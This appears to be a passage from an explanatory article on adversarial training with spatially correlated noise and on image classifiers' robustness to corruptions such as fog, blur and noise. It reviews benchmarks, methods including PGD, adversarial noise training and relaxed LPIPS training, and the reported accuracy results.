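# Adversarial training with spatially correlated noise, and robustness to natural image corruptions

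## Corrupted images, adversarial training and what correlated noise is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a label such as "frog" or "school bus". A network that does well on clean photographs often does much worse on images degraded by snow, camera motion or heavy compression, which people can mostly still recognise. Some remedies add noise to the training images, and some of these search for the noise that most harms the network's performance. Adversarial training with spatially correlated noise is one such method. It uses noise that changes neighbouring pixels together, because snow, fog and blur also change whole patches of an image at once.

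The network receives an image as a list $x$ of $N$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A 32 by 32 colour image has $N = 3{,}072$, and a 224 by 224 one has $N = 150{,}528$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $N$ numbers added to the image. A corruption is a change such as noise, blur, snow or compression that leaves the content recognisable and isn't designed to fool a particular classifier.

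### The ImageNet-C benchmark

The usual test of robustness to corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
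|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The rules allow training on other distortions but discourage training on these 15, because the benchmark tests how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group.

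The weather and blur in ImageNet-C are simulated. For example, a program draws fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like patterns, and makes frost by laying a semi-transparent picture of ice over the photograph. Some of these effects match real conditions better than others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on photographs from real snow, fog, rain and night. Across models, the average simulated score correlated with the average real score at 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, so a model's rank in simulated fog was a poor guide to its rank in real fog. For models that classify whole images, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution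 Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to naturally occurring ones weakly at most, though the natural changes in that study went well beyond weather.

Scoring works by comparison with AlexNet, an early deep network. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E_s(f,c)$ be the error rate at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f,c)=\frac{E_1(f,c)+\dots+E_5(f,c)}{E_1(\mathrm{AlexNet},c)+\dots+E_5(\mathrm{AlexNet},c)},$$

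and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in percent. Lower is better. The division keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7 after ordinary training. It made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, then, although on clean images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%).

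Because mCE is an average, it can fall even when a network gets no better at classifying images with snow or blur. If a new training method halved ResNet-50's corruption error on the three noises and changed nothing else, its mCE would drop from 76.7 to about 68.5. Judging claims about correlated noise therefore requires the scores on the 12 non-noise corruptions. It also requires clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted test images that the network labels correctly, because a method can trade some clean accuracy for robustness.

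### Adversarial training within a norm bound

Adversarial training was first developed because, for most networks, an algorithm with access to the network can find a change $\delta$ to an image that is too small for a person to see but flips the network's label. Researchers measure the size of $\delta$ with a norm. Two common norms are the largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed.

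Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training problem in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds, for each image separately, the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under these perturbations. The formulation is attractive because if the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, none of them can fool the network.

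No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard method approximates it by projected gradient descent. (The name comes from descending the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.) The search starts from zero or from a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves $\delta$ a little way in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

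$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the perturbation $\delta$ back within the size limit $\varepsilon$. Under the largest-change norm, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each value of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, the step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks $\delta$ as a whole. A variant that needs less computation, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. After the search, the network gets an ordinary training update on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and they trust it because the many separate maxima they found had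 very similar losses.

The guarantee covers only changes inside the budget, so it does not extend to corruptions such as snow. As Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, corrupted images lie very far from clean ones in these norms. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on a 32-by-32 colour picture has a Euclidean length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, but one of the models they analyse was trained with a budget of 0.1. The aims also differ, because adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point near each image, whereas ImageNet-C measures average error over random, untargeted changes. Any help that norm-bounded adversarial training gives against corruptions has to come from generalisation beyond the budget, and only experiments can show how much there is.

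### Covariance, correlation length and spatial frequency

The three types of noise in ImageNet-C are independent from pixel to pixel, meaning that the random draw for one pixel carries no information about the draw for its neighbour. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a noise-resistant network design, gives the formulas. Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value. Shot noise replaces each value with a random count whose average is proportional to the brightness there, and impulse noise turns a random fraction of the values fully dark or fully bright. In spatially correlated noise, nearby pixels tend to brighten or darken together.

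For noise that averages to zero, the covariance of pixels $i$ and $j$ is the average of the product $\delta_i\delta_j$ over many draws. It is positive if their noise values tend to move the same way and zero if they are independent. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the covariance of every pair of pixels. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each pixel's noise (the squared standard deviations), and all other entries are zero when the noise is independent across pixels.

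Even for a 32-by-32 colour picture, the covariance matrix has more than nine million entries. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) avoids storing it by treating covariance as a function of the distance $r$ between two pixels. Its test noise has covariance $\exp(-r/\zeta)$ within a colour channel, where $\zeta$ is the distance over which covariance falls to $1/e$, or about 37%, of its value at zero. That distance is one definition of correlation length. Other authors use the term for the distance beyond which pixels are uncorrelated, so a correlation length of three pixels can mean different things in different papers.

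The noise can also be described as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, and high-frequency waves flip from one pixel to the next. The power of the noise at each frequency is the Fourier transform of its covariance function (the Wiener–Khinchin theorem). Independent noise has covariance only at distance zero, and the transform of a single spike is flat, so its power is the same at all frequencies. When the covariance is positive over several pixels, its transform peaks at frequency zero. Compared with independent noise of the same standard deviation, noise in a single row of pixels with exponential covariance and $\zeta = 2$ has about four times the power at the lowest frequency and about a quarter of the power at the highest.

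Frequency matters because natural images and some corruptions are spread unevenly across frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured natural images and found them concentrated at low frequencies. Contrast changes and simulated fog are also concentrated there. Gaussian noise is spread evenly across frequencies, so a larger share of it is at high frequencies.

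A small calculation shows what a network can do about each kind of noise. Take noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, towards the mild end of the benchmark's range, and average it over a block of nine pixels. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two different pixels in the block (their covariance divided by the variance), the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{9}\,(1 + 8\rho).$$

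The standard deviation shrinks to 0.033 with independent noise ($\rho = 0$), but only to 0.075 at $\rho = 0.5$. With fully correlated noise ($\rho = 1$) it stays at 0.1, because all nine pixels carry the same error and averaging cancels none of it. A convolutional network needs only one filter to average over a three-by-three block, so a network that trains on independent noise can easily learn to do this, but it protects the network only against independent noise. The block would have to be much wider than twenty pixels to average away noise that is correlated over twenty pixels, and averaging over a block that wide would also remove much of the frog.

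Subtracting neighbouring pixels does the reverse, removing fully correlated noise and raising independent noise from 0.1 to 0.14. Yin and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they filtered a network's input images. A low-pass filter improved performance on noise and blur but worsened it on fog and contrast. Performance fell on every corruption and on clean images with a high-pass filter, so a network cannot avoid low-frequency corruption just by relying on fine detail.

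### Two meanings of "pixel-independent"

Norm-bounded perturbations and independent noise can both be called "pixel-independent", but in different senses. For a norm bound, the term describes the constraint. The largest-change norm lets each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of its neighbours. The Euclidean norm makes all pixels share one budget, but it still ignores position, since shuffling the pixels of a perturbation leaves its length unchanged. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 produces a faint, even haze, while brightening a random half and darkening the rest by the same amount produces static, yet the two perturbations have the same size under both norms.

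Projected gradient descent searches within the constraint for a perturbation fitted to one image and one network. The gradient it follows depends on the edges in that image and the filters in that network, so neighbouring values in the perturbation can easily be correlated. Roth and colleagues measured short-range correlation in such perturbations.

Noise is independent across pixels when its distribution makes the probability of a whole pattern the product of the probabilities of its pixel values. Covariance in this sense is a property of a distribution or a collection of perturbations, so a single fixed perturbation has none.

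The alternatives to standard adversarial training differ from it in the spatial structure of the perturbations and in what the adversary, the algorithm that searches for harmful changes, chooses. In norm-bounded training, the adversary chooses a perturbation for each image. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) proposed adversarial noise training (ANT), in which the adversary chooses a single noise distribution for all images and the training procedure draws noise from it at random. A random draw cannot line up with the edges in a particular image, so it generally has to be larger to do the same damage. One version of ANT, ANT1x1, uses independent noise, while another, ANT3x3, uses noise correlated over about three pixels. ANT3x3 differs from norm-bounded training in both the adversary and the spatial structure,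 so a difference in their scores could come from either. Comparing ANT3x3 with ANT1x1 comes much closer to isolating the effect of the correlation.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that training on perturbations that resemble natural corruptions improves robustness to those corruptions more than training on perturbations that don't. Rusak and colleagues reason that rain and snow produce locally correlated patterns, so training noise should be able to contain such patterns too.

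Some general support comes from non-adversarial training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 different combinations of nine simple image changes, such as shifts and colour adjustments. They described each change by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a separate network, and measured how close the nearest training change came to each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the nearest training change was closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, training on shifted images helped against motion blur, even though no training image contained motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. But when they built new corruptions that were deliberately unlike the benchmark's, training schemes designed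 for robustness lost much of their advantage.

It is less clear whether this applies to correlated noise, because that study measured similarity in a network's features, and covariance describes a change in much less detail. Two kinds of change can have the same covariance matrix and look nothing alike. Blur is a difficult case because it makes a picture smooth by removing fine detail, and Yin and colleagues found that the change made by many of the blurs is mostly in the high frequencies. On frequency alone, smooth noise is much more like fog than like blur.

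A fair test also has to hold the amount of noise fixed. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, do this for noise injected into a network's hidden layers rather than its input. They compare noise with a full covariance matrix, noise with only the diagonal of that matrix, and noise with the same variance for every unit, rescaling all three to the same average variance. For noise in the image, the equivalent is to compare correlated and independent noise at equal strength, and then with each at its own best strength, which may differ.

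## Standard adversarial training tested on corrupted images

In 2020 Rusak and colleagues found that two networks that other groups had adversarially trained to resist attacks did worse on ImageNet-C than ordinarily trained networks of the same kind. Norm-bounded adversarial training had been an obvious candidate for robustness to snow or blur because it trains a network on the most harmful small changes an algorithm can find. ResNet-50's average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 39.2% with ordinary training and 29.1% with adversarial training. For ResNet-152, a deeper relative whose adversarial version had extra denoising layers, the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%. On the 12 non-noise corruptions alone, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by about as much, from 42.3% to 32.0%.

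The averages hide large differences between corruptions (accuracy in percent):

| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
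| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

Part of the average loss on corrupted images is a general loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the ordinary one, which is a larger drop than its average on corrupted images. But a general loss can't explain why accuracy fell by 40 points on fog and rose by almost nine points on pixelation.

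Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool the network when added to almost any image. This training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 21.1% to 22.2%, but when the three noise corruptions were excluded, the average fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

A norm bound allows perturbations that are highly correlated from pixel to pixel, and training on such perturbations had not helped with corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues therefore began adversarial noise training with noise that is independent across pixels, and added local correlation only afterwards.

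### Earlier results on small images

The ImageNet result contradicted some earlier evidence. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group and found that its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.9%, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. Gaussian noise training did about as well, at 81.2%. (Their set of 15 corruptions had speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.)

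Most of that gain came from the noise corruptions. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 59.3% to 82.8%, but average accuracy on the 12 other corruptions in their set rose only from 80.7% to 81.8%. Accuracy on frosted-glass blur rose from 51.1% to 80.2%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90.4% to 72.7% and on contrast from 92.2% to 77.0%. The fog and contrast losses therefore appear on CIFAR-10 too, though they are much smaller than on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues could not check ImageNet because no suitable adversarially trained network was publicly available.

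They also had a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help against noise, which is easiest to see for a linear classifier. Suppose an image lies at distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary, and let $w$ be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length one. Only the part of the noise along $w$ can carry the image across. For independent Gaussian noise that part has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate is

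$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary at distance 0.23, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 5.5 away from the clean one. Moving the boundary back by just 0.1 would cut the error rate to about 0.04%. This is how training with a tiny budget can protect a network against noise that is fifty times as long.

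Ford and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they measured stayed close to this relationship, even though real networks are not linear. But the argument doesn't extend to correlated noise. With covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard deviation along $w$ is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ instead of $\sigma$, so the error rate depends on the direction of the boundary as well as its distance. Training could push the boundary further away and still increase errors under smooth noise if it also turned $w$ towards smooth patterns.

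Handwritten digits were an exception, because adversarial training lowered accuracy on them even in independent noise. In Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, an adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of digits from the MNIST set correctly, while an ordinary network classified 96.9% correctly. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes without giving general robustness to noise. *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, the supplement to the conference version of Rusak and colleagues' study, gives similar results on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy there from 86.9% to 75.6%, and accuracy on brightness changes from 88% to 27%.

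### Choosing the budget for corruptions

Kireev and colleagues argued in 2021 that the earlier studies had used existing networks trained with budgets suited to adversarial attacks, and had never tuned the budget for corruptions. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. For small budgets they used a single-step attack, which takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training.

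Adversarial training that let each pixel change by up to 8/255, the usual limit in work on attacks, gave 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training. A limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% with ordinary training to 93.3%. The proposed explanation is that a larger limit lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images eventually falls with it.

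The budget only partly explains the conflicting results, because the network that Ford and colleagues tested was also trained at 8/255 and still did better than its ordinary counterpart. Kireev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to that network's much greater width and different training settings.

The Euclidean norm did slightly better, reaching 83.4% at its best budget, 0.1. The best budget varied with the corruption (accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in percent; a budget of 0 is ordinary training):

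| Euclidean budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Frosted glass | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
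| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

At every perturbation budget, standard adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, the two corruptions most concentrated at low spatial frequencies. The losses appear even at a budget of 0.01 and grow with each larger budget.

Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets by their scores on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. When they chose again using the benchmark's four extra corruptions, they got the same budgets in all but one case, where the change did not affect test accuracy.

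The gains are much smaller on larger photographs. A full budget search on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so the search used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class. Ordinary training scored 47.5% on the corrupted images. Adversarial training scored 47.7% with the best budget on the largest pixel change and 48.4% with the best budget on Euclidean distance, and clean accuracy barely changed. Careful tuning thus avoided the ten-point loss that Rusak and colleagues saw, but it improved accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point.

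### Overfitting to one noise level

If adversarial training helps partly by making a network robust to noise, adding noise to the training images should also help, and it takes less computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training with Gaussian noise on every image at first gave 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training with the Euclidean norm.

Kireev and colleagues explain the gap by the geometry of noise in many dimensions. The length of a Gaussian noise vector with $N$ independent entries is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\sigma = 0.05$ that is 2.77, and nearly every draw falls within 3% of it. Training on such noise therefore lowers the average loss on a thin spherical shell around each image:

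$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{N}}\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

This objective does not require the loss to be low inside the shell, where the clean image and images with milder noise lie. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss in a ball around the clean image, so if that maximum is low, the loss is low throughout the ball, including at the clean image itself.

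To test the explanation, they added noise of varying strength to 1,000 test images and measured the loss. The network trained at $\sigma = 0.05$ had its lowest loss just below that level, and higher loss with weaker or stronger noise. They call this σ-overfitting because the network has fitted the amount of noise as well as its type. The adversarially trained network had no such dip in loss.

The fix is to leave half of each training batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done, so that training also lowers the loss at the centre of the shell. With each version at its best noise level, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0% and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. The effect was larger on ImageNet-100, where noise on every image lowered corruption accuracy to 46.7%, below ordinary training, even at the weakest level tested ($\sigma = 0.001$). With half the images clean, it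 rose to 55.2%, although clean accuracy dropped from 86.6% to 83.8%. The loss there still peaked at a noise level between clean images and the training noise, so the fix was incomplete.

Making the same change to adversarial training, so that half of each batch was clean, gave slightly worse results than using fully adversarial batches. AdvProp, which processes clean and adversarial images with separate normalisation layers, improved on plain adversarial training by only 0.2 points.

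A comparison on full ImageNet supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 with noise added to every image, drawing the noise's standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.4, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. According to the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, the same type of network improved from 41.6% to 49.5% when half the training images were clean and the rest had noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.4. But that network started from pretrained weights, while Ford and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so the clean images may not explain all of the larger gain.

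The full benchmark unfairly favors training with Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and shot and impulse noise resemble it. On the 12 non-noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the per-corruption scores that Kireev and colleagues report average 80.1% for ordinary training, 79.4% for training with noise on every image, 83.9% for training with noise on half the images, and 83.8% for adversarial training with the Euclidean norm. In this experiment, searching for the worst perturbation had no advantage over adding random noise to half the images, outside the noise corruptions.

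### From pixel distance to perceptual distance

Another possible weakness of norm-bounded training is that it measures perturbations by pixel distance, which is a poor guide to how badly a corruption damages an image. At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, fog and brightness changes have similar Euclidean lengths (10.2 and 13.0), but fog causes far more errors. The length of elastic distortions falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity increases.

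An alternative is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. Let $\phi_l(x)$ be the list of activations in layer $l$, and let $\Delta_l=\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)$ be the difference between the two images in that layer. For a network with $L$ layers, the distance is the square root of a weighted sum of squared lengths:

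$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')=\sqrt{\alpha_1\|\Delta_1\|_2^2+\dots+\alpha_L\|\Delta_L\|_2^2}\,.$$

LPIPS uses weights $\alpha_l$ fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. By this measure, a severely fogged image is much further from the clean image than a severely brightened one (0.33 against 0.13). Kireev and colleagues found that, for every group of corruptions except noise, LPIPS tracks a network's error rate across severities better than Euclidean distance does.

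Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had already built adversarial training on this distance. Their perceptual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most while keeping the LPIPS distance within $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon .$$

The constraint is hard to enforce because no formula brings a perturbation back within a distance limit when a neural network defines the distance. For a pixel budget, this takes one line of arithmetic. One attack approximates both the loss and the network's activations by linear functions at every step, solves the resulting system of equations iteratively, and then searches for a rescaling that satisfies the constraint. Another subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget,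 and repeats the search with several penalty strengths. Training uses a faster version, Fast PAT, which increases the penalty on a fixed schedule and skips the final correction that would bring the perturbation within the budget. With the recommended ten steps, it still needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network for each batch.

Kireev and colleagues replaced this search with an easier problem. Consider first a distance that uses a single layer, and split the classifier into the part up to that layer, $\phi$, and the rest, $h$. The network's output for the perturbed image is then $h(\phi(x+\delta))$. Now introduce a slack variable for the change in activations,

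$$\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

With this notation the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\tilde\delta}\;L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad \tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

Nothing has changed so far except the notation. The second constraint is the hard one, because it requires some actual image to produce the change in activations. Kireev and colleagues drop it. The pixel perturbation $\delta$ then disappears from the problem, leaving

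$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big),$$

which is ordinary Euclidean adversarial training applied to a hidden layer. Dropping a constraint can only enlarge the set of permitted perturbations, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one. The price is that the network may train against activations that no image would ever produce.

With several layers, the network is a chain $g_L\circ\cdots\circ g_1$, and each selected layer receives its own perturbation:

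$$\max_{\tilde\delta^{(1)},\dots,\tilde\delta^{(L)}}L\big(g_L(\cdots g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})\cdots+\tilde\delta^{(L)}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta^{(l)}\|_2\le\varepsilon_l .$$

A further relaxation replaces LPIPS's single budget for the weighted sum over all layers with a separate limit for each layer. The LPIPS formula would give limits of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha_l}$, but its original weights no longer apply because the activations now come from the network in training and change as it learns. After trying several rules, Kireev and colleagues chose $\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\frac{d_l}{d_{\mathrm{in}}}\varepsilon$, where $d_l$ is the number of activations in layer $l$ and $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of input values. After these relaxations, the method is only loosely linked to human judgements of similarity.

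Kireev and colleagues call the method relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), and it needs only one attack step. For each batch, it computes the gradient of the loss at the input and at five points inside the network, moves each selected layer's values by $\varepsilon_l$ along its gradient, and updates the parameters on the perturbed result. When they attacked the trained networks within an LPIPS budget, those trained with RLAT were more robust than those trained with Euclidean adversarial training or Fast PAT, so the relaxation seems to preserve the robustness to LPIPS-bounded attacks that the perceptual method was meant to provide.

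### What relaxed perceptual training gained

The table compares RLAT with the other methods from the same study, each with a tuned budget or noise level (accuracy in percent; the non-noise column averages the reported per-corruption scores):

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, all 15 | CIFAR-10-C, 12 non-noise | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
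| Gaussian noise, all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise, half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 93.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 48.8 |

RLAT beats Euclidean adversarial training by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, and repeated runs of RLAT varied by only about 0.2 points. Nearly all of this gain is on the three noise corruptions. On the other corruptions the advantage is 0.2 points or less, because small losses elsewhere offset an improvement on frosted glass from 77.2% to 80.4%. Fog and contrast again got slightly worse, although RLAT's distance is meant to capture what people see and might have been expected to help most with weather.

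Fast PAT was less accurate than RLAT. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.6% in the study's main results and 82.4% in the breakdown by severity. On ImageNet-100-C it scored 45.2%, with clean accuracy of only 71.5%. The ImageNet-100 comparison is unfair to Fast PAT because Kireev and colleagues used a network that Fast PAT's inventors had trained for robustness to attacks, and did not retune it for corruptions.

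The methods also differ greatly in training time. On one graphics processor, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 0.8 hours, adversarial training 1.3, RLAT 1.8 and Fast PAT 9.4. On ImageNet-100, ordinary training took 3.9 hours and RLAT took 6.2.

Kireev and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C it fell from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.5% with Euclidean adversarial training and 9.9% with RLAT. Some of this improvement could come from the networks being less confident, but both methods still had lower error after each network's confidence was rescaled using clean images (11.3% for ordinary training, 5.8% for Euclidean and 5.1% for RLAT). On ImageNet-100-C the benefit was small, and training with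 the largest-pixel-change norm raised the error from 10.0% to 12.4%.

RLAT can also be combined with other methods. Adding it to AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of each training image, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 86.6% to 88.5%. On ImageNet-100-C, it raised AugMix's accuracy from 52.3% to 54.8%, a larger gain than RLAT achieved on its own. AugMix with simple Euclidean adversarial training scored 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C, so the perceptual part of RLAT again added little.

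### Work from 2025 and 2026

These experiments all date from 2019 to 2021 and use networks trained on fairly small, clean image datasets. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a newer corruption benchmark, points out that models trained on images from across the web have already seen the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how robust those models are to unseen types of corruption.

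Recent work on adversarial training fits the view that protecting what a network has already learned also helps on corrupted images. *Generalist++* (2025), a method for softening the trade-offs of adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 77.8%, from 75.2% with the standard procedure. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) adapts large pretrained networks with less memory than full adversarial training. On three of five benchmarks, its networks lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy under corruptions and other shifts. This measure can be misleading, because a network can score well on it by having little clean accuracy to lose.

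Adversarial training can also help outside image recognition, as *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports for recordings of birds. But it is not guaranteed to help. It discourages a network from using features that tiny, targeted changes can disrupt. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that such features are not necessarily fragile under other changes. A network that stops using them may therefore lose information that would have survived a corruption.

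Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, work out when norm-bounded perturbations help in a simple model of another kind of shift. Each example has a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature, which matches it in most training examples. In photographs of birds, the core feature might be the bird's shape and the spurious one a background of water. The spurious feature matches the label in only half of the test examples, so a classifier that relies on it does badly.

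To make the mathematics tractable, the analysis uses a linear classifier trained on clean data, data perturbed once against that classifier, and a second classifier trained on the perturbed data. A perturbation limited by its Euclidean norm shifts each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gives it, while one limited by the largest change to any feature shifts every feature by the same amount.

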